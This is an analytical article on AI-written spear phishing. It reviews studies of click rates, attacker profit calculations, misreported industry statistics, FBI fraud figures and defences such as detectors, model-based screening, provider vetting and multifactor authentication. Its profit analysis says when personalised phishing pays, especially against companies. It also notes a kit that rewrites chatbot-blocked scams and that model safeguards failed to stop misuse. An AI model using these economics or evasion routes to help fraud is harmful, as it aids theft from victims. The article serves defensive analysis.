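Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people some harmless emails along with either AI emails based on Instagram posts or real spear-phishing emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average suspicion was 2.75 for the AI emails, 3.11 for the harmless emails shown with them, and 4.44 for the real phishing. These ratings are hard to interpret because the real phishing came from a database of reported emails, so someone had already spotted each attempt. The raters also weren't the people the AI emails were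 meant for, so they could judge whether an email sounded personal but couldn't notice if it named the wrong friend or a trip that never happened.

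## Costs, real fraud and defences

By 2026, researchers could produce a personalised phishing email for a few cents. None measured how much money such emails would bring in, so it is hard to say whether the large-scale fraud the Singapore team warned of in 2021 would be profitable. The best-known estimate is a profit of about $98 an hour, but this depends on an unusually high click rate and two assumed figures.

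Criminals use AI for phishing, though complaints that mention AI accounted for only about 4% of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The two defences Lim's team proposed, a detector of machine-written text and vetting by AI providers, would stop little phishing today.

### What a phishing email earns

Heiding and colleagues estimated an attacker's income from three numbers: the click rate, the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker) and the payoff, which is the average sum taken from a victim. Multiplied together, they give the expected revenue from one email. The attacker also has to pay for the email and gives up time that could have gone into an ordinary job:

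profit per hour = emails per hour × (click rate × conversion rate × payoff − cost per email) − hourly wage

In their trial, 53.8% of recipients clicked on the fully automated emails. With a payoff of $136 and a conversion rate of 2.35%, the revenue per email is 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or about $1.72. The AI model and the sending domain cost five cents per email, which leaves $1.67. At one email a minute, that makes about $100 an hour, or $98 after subtracting the global average hourly wage of $2.25.

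The researchers measured the click rate but not the payoff or the conversion rate. The $136 payoff is an industry estimate. They found no credible conversion rate for phishing, so they used rates from legitimate marketing, where the median is 2.35% and industries range from 0.6% for real estate to 7.9% for food and drink. They acknowledged that the true rate for phishing could be higher, because people who fall for an email may be easy to deceive again, or lower, because some will recognise that the linked page is fake.

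The click rate of 54% is also far above the 10% that Czybik and colleagues measured among university employees. The table applies the formula to both, with a wage of $2.25 an hour:

| Email | Click rate | Minutes per email | Hourly profit at 0.6% conversion | At 2.35% | At 7.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Heiding's trial | 54% | 1 | $21 | $98 | $342 |
| AI, university experiment | 10% | 1 | −$0.35 | $14 | $59 |
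| Human experts, as Heiding's team counted their time | 54% | 30 | −$1.40 | $1.20 | $9.40 |
| Human experts, reusing one text | 54% | 1 | $24 | $101 | $346 |

At a click rate of 10%, the attacker earns about $14 an hour at the middle conversion rate and roughly breaks even at the lowest rate. Someone who could earn the average American wage of $34.55 an hour would gain from phishing only at the highest conversion rate.

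The third and fourth rows differ only in the time spent on each email. Heiding and colleagues counted 30 minutes for every expert email, although the experts had reused a single text. If reusing it took a minute per recipient, the expert email would be slightly more profitable than the AI ones. The same correction turns the control group's old spam message from a small loss into a profit of about $19 an hour.

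A single message might be less effective on a more varied audience, which is a reasonable argument for using AI in large campaigns. But the researchers found that AI phishing is always more profitable largely because they counted the writing time again for every recipient.

The university experiment allows a fairer comparison. Among employees with public information, 10.4% clicked on AI spear phishing and 5.9% on generic emails. At the middle conversion rate, an attacker earns about 28 cents per personalised email and about 18 cents per generic one, not counting their time. At the lowest conversion rate, the generic email earns slightly more because it costs less.

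An extra ten cents per email adds up in a large campaign, but the attacker first needs the software. Heiding and colleagues estimated that theirs took 260 hours to develop, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. At the click rate from their study and the middle conversion rate, an attacker would recover this cost after about 9,900 emails. At a 10% click rate, it would take about 69,000. If the attacker could send generic emails instead, the extra gain from personalisation would cover the development cost only after more than 150,000 emails. But many attackers would spend less. Hazell set up a simpler process in a few hours, and AI can now write much of the code.

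Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. If each paying victim took an hour of work, the $98 would fall to about $55. But they put the possible payoff from targeted fraud against companies at more than $10,000. At $10,000, even a 10% click rate and the lowest conversion rate would bring in $6 per email. Personalisation is therefore most clearly worthwhile against companies, and the gain could be close to nothing for small thefts from individuals.

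### A trial result presented as real attacks

Microsoft has repeated the results of Heiding's trial as if they described actual crime. According to Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), AI-enhanced campaigns "now achieve" a click rate of 54%, 4.5 times that of traditional methods, and could raise profits up to 50-fold. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes 54% as the click rate "we are seeing" when attackers use AI, compared with about 12% for more traditional campaigns.

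Heiding and colleagues had reported the same click rates of 54% and 12% and the same 50-fold increase in profit. The figures almost certainly come from their work, so each click rate is based on only 26 volunteers. The researchers calculated the increase in profit from a model that assumes a payoff. It is not clear how they arrived at 50, since their table implies that AI earns about 80 times as much per hour as the experts at the middle conversion rate and 36 times as much at the highest.

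PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* repeats the claim and attributes it to Microsoft's annual security report. Microsoft described the difference as a "450% increase", but a rate 4.5 times as high is a 350% increase.

Heiding's later work also points to lower rates. In 2025 he and the news agency Reuters tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, still far below 54%. A click rate for AI-written emails alone also doesn't show whether older people are more vulnerable to them than to human-written ones.

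### How much fraud involves AI

The evidence that criminals use AI for phishing is stronger than the evidence of how much it helps them. In its April 2026 article, Microsoft wrote that attackers use AI to research targets and write more convincing messages, typically with a human still involved. TunaPhish divided the work the same way. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Organised crime operating like a tech startup*, reported that a criminal phishing service was using AI to personalise emails and that its AI-enabled attacks had grown by 1,380% in 2026. Growth rates like this are easy to reach from a low starting point.

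According to Microsoft, the subscription service Tycoon2FA sent tens of millions of phishing emails a month and was linked to nearly 100,000 organisations compromised since 2023. Its customers could get email templates, infrastructure and distribution from separate suppliers. Microsoft attributed the service's success to this division of labour, not to AI-written emails. It compared the effect to that of AI because both give ordinary criminals abilities that once required expertise.

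The FBI published its first figures on AI in its report on internet crime in 2025. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* gives 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the totals for all internet crime at 1,008,597 complaints and nearly $21 billion in losses. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and about 4% of losses.

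A complaint that mentions AI does not prove that the criminal used it, and victims often can't tell when a criminal did. The FBI thought the figures might be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Of the $893 million, $632 million was lost to investment scams, which leaves $261 million for every other kind of crime, including phishing. The FBI had not counted AI separately before, so there is no trend to report yet.

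beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, put 2025 losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group adjusted the FBI's data for unreported crime, which made its estimate of all losses about seven times the FBI's total. Its AI figure is also about seven times the FBI's $893 million, so it appears to be the FBI's figure with the same adjustment and adds little information about AI.

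Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to internet crime of all kinds, 37% more than in 2024. Nobody has shown how much of the increase is due to AI.

### Detecting machine-written text

In 2021, Lim and colleagues proposed a detector that looked for predictable wording. They adapted GLTR, a tool that researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab released in 2019. GLTR uses a language model to rank the possible next words at each point in a text by how likely they are. People choose unlikely words more often than text generators, which mostly pick words near the top of this ranking. In the team's samples, human writers used words outside the top 100 predictions 7.23 times as often as GPT-3 did.

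The difference is large, but it is an average, not an error rate for individual emails. A short email may contain only a few unlikely words, whether a person or a model wrote it. People had also edited the emails the team sent, which may have made them harder to detect than raw model output.

The method has probably become less reliable since. When Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether emails were machine-written, it recognised those from the older GPT-3.5 more easily than those from newer models. Criminals are also trying to hide the signs. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 phishing kit that removes typical patterns of machine writing. Even a perfect detector would be of limited use now, because so many people write ordinary work emails with AI.

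It is more useful to ask a model whether an email is suspicious than to ask who wrote it. Heiding and colleagues tested this with 363 phishing emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 353 of them (97.25%). It caught every email written by AI or human experts. The ten it missed were all among the 53 everyday phishing emails, which the researchers had expected to be the easiest to detect. GPT-4o flagged only about a quarter of the phishing emails.

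Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 18%. Heiding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of all emails are phishing. At that rate, 10,000 emails would include 100 phishing emails, and a filter as sensitive as Claude would catch 97 of them. With a false-alarm rate of just 1%, it would also flag 99 legitimate emails. A usable automatic filter would need a much lower false-alarm rate, which a test with 18 legitimate emails can't establish.

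The phishing emails were not very varied. The researchers' own tool had generated 301 of the 363 using the same template of instructions, so Claude may partly have recognised features of that tool. Claude also often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, but an email from a colleague's hijacked account would come from a genuine address.

By contrast, Czybik and colleagues reported that their university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 phishing emails. The emails in their experiment bypassed the filter, so this result apparently comes from a separate check. In Heiding's trial, the emails did go through filters, which blocked none of the AI emails, although they had stopped some older phishing texts in pilot tests.

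The two detection results suggest that this kind of commercial filter misses well-written phishing that a language model could catch. They are not a direct comparison of Claude with a filter, however, because the emails were different and a filter has to handle an organisation's entire mail with few false alarms. Heiding and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Opara and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's phishing emails got past major providers' filters but a detector based on writing style was 96% accurate.

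Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to such screening. Heiding and colleagues calculated that checking 1,000 emails would cost between $3 and $9 with models available in 2025. The attacker still pays less, because the defender has to check legitimate emails too. If 1% of emails are phishing, the defender spends 34 to 89 cents per phishing email, while the attacker spends about five cents. The researchers estimate that screening would already be worthwhile in some cases, though they calculated the avoided losses using the same payoff and conversion rates they had assumed for the attackers' profits.

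### Vetting users and limiting the damage

In 2021 it was reasonable to hope that AI providers would keep criminals from using their models. GPT-3 ran only on machines that OpenAI controlled or approved, and until that November, new customers had to join a waiting list. Lim and colleagues wanted providers to vet customers more systematically.

Requests for phishing emails are hard to block because they can look like requests for ordinary ones. Heiding and colleagues argue that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also hinder honest users. They found that safeguards in the models they tested did not reliably prevent misuse. Providers can still look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and close accounts, but an attacker who sends thousands of tailored emails may resemble a marketing company.

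Capable open-weight models are a bigger problem for the proposal. Anyone can download and run them, as Czybik's team did, and no provider can vet the users or withdraw the models. Vetting still had some value at the time of that study, because ChatGPT produced better target profiles than the open-weight models. But this advantage of monitored services will matter less as open-weight models improve.

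Defenders can act against the rest of a phishing operation regardless of which model wrote the emails. In early 2026, Microsoft worked with Europol and companies to seize 330 domains belonging to Tycoon2FA. KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the number of phishing emails Microsoft detected fell from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June. Microsoft credited the seizure with declines in several major phishing techniques, but its *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter.

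Organisations can also limit the damage from a successful phishing email. Czybik and colleagues recommend restricting what each account can access, so that one stolen password does not expose the whole network. They prioritise this over awareness training, on which the evidence is mixed, and over removing personal details from websites. Their results give little support to removing personal details, since the people with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on AI spear phishing.

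Another protection is multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password. Microsoft (2025) wrote in its *Digital Defense Report* that it blocks over 99% of attempts to log in with a valid stolen password. However, Tycoon2FA was built to defeat ordinary multifactor authentication by intercepting the login as it happened. Microsoft therefore recommends phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys, which work only on the genuine website. These methods protect a password however convincing the email is, but they can't stop an employee from paying a fake invoice.
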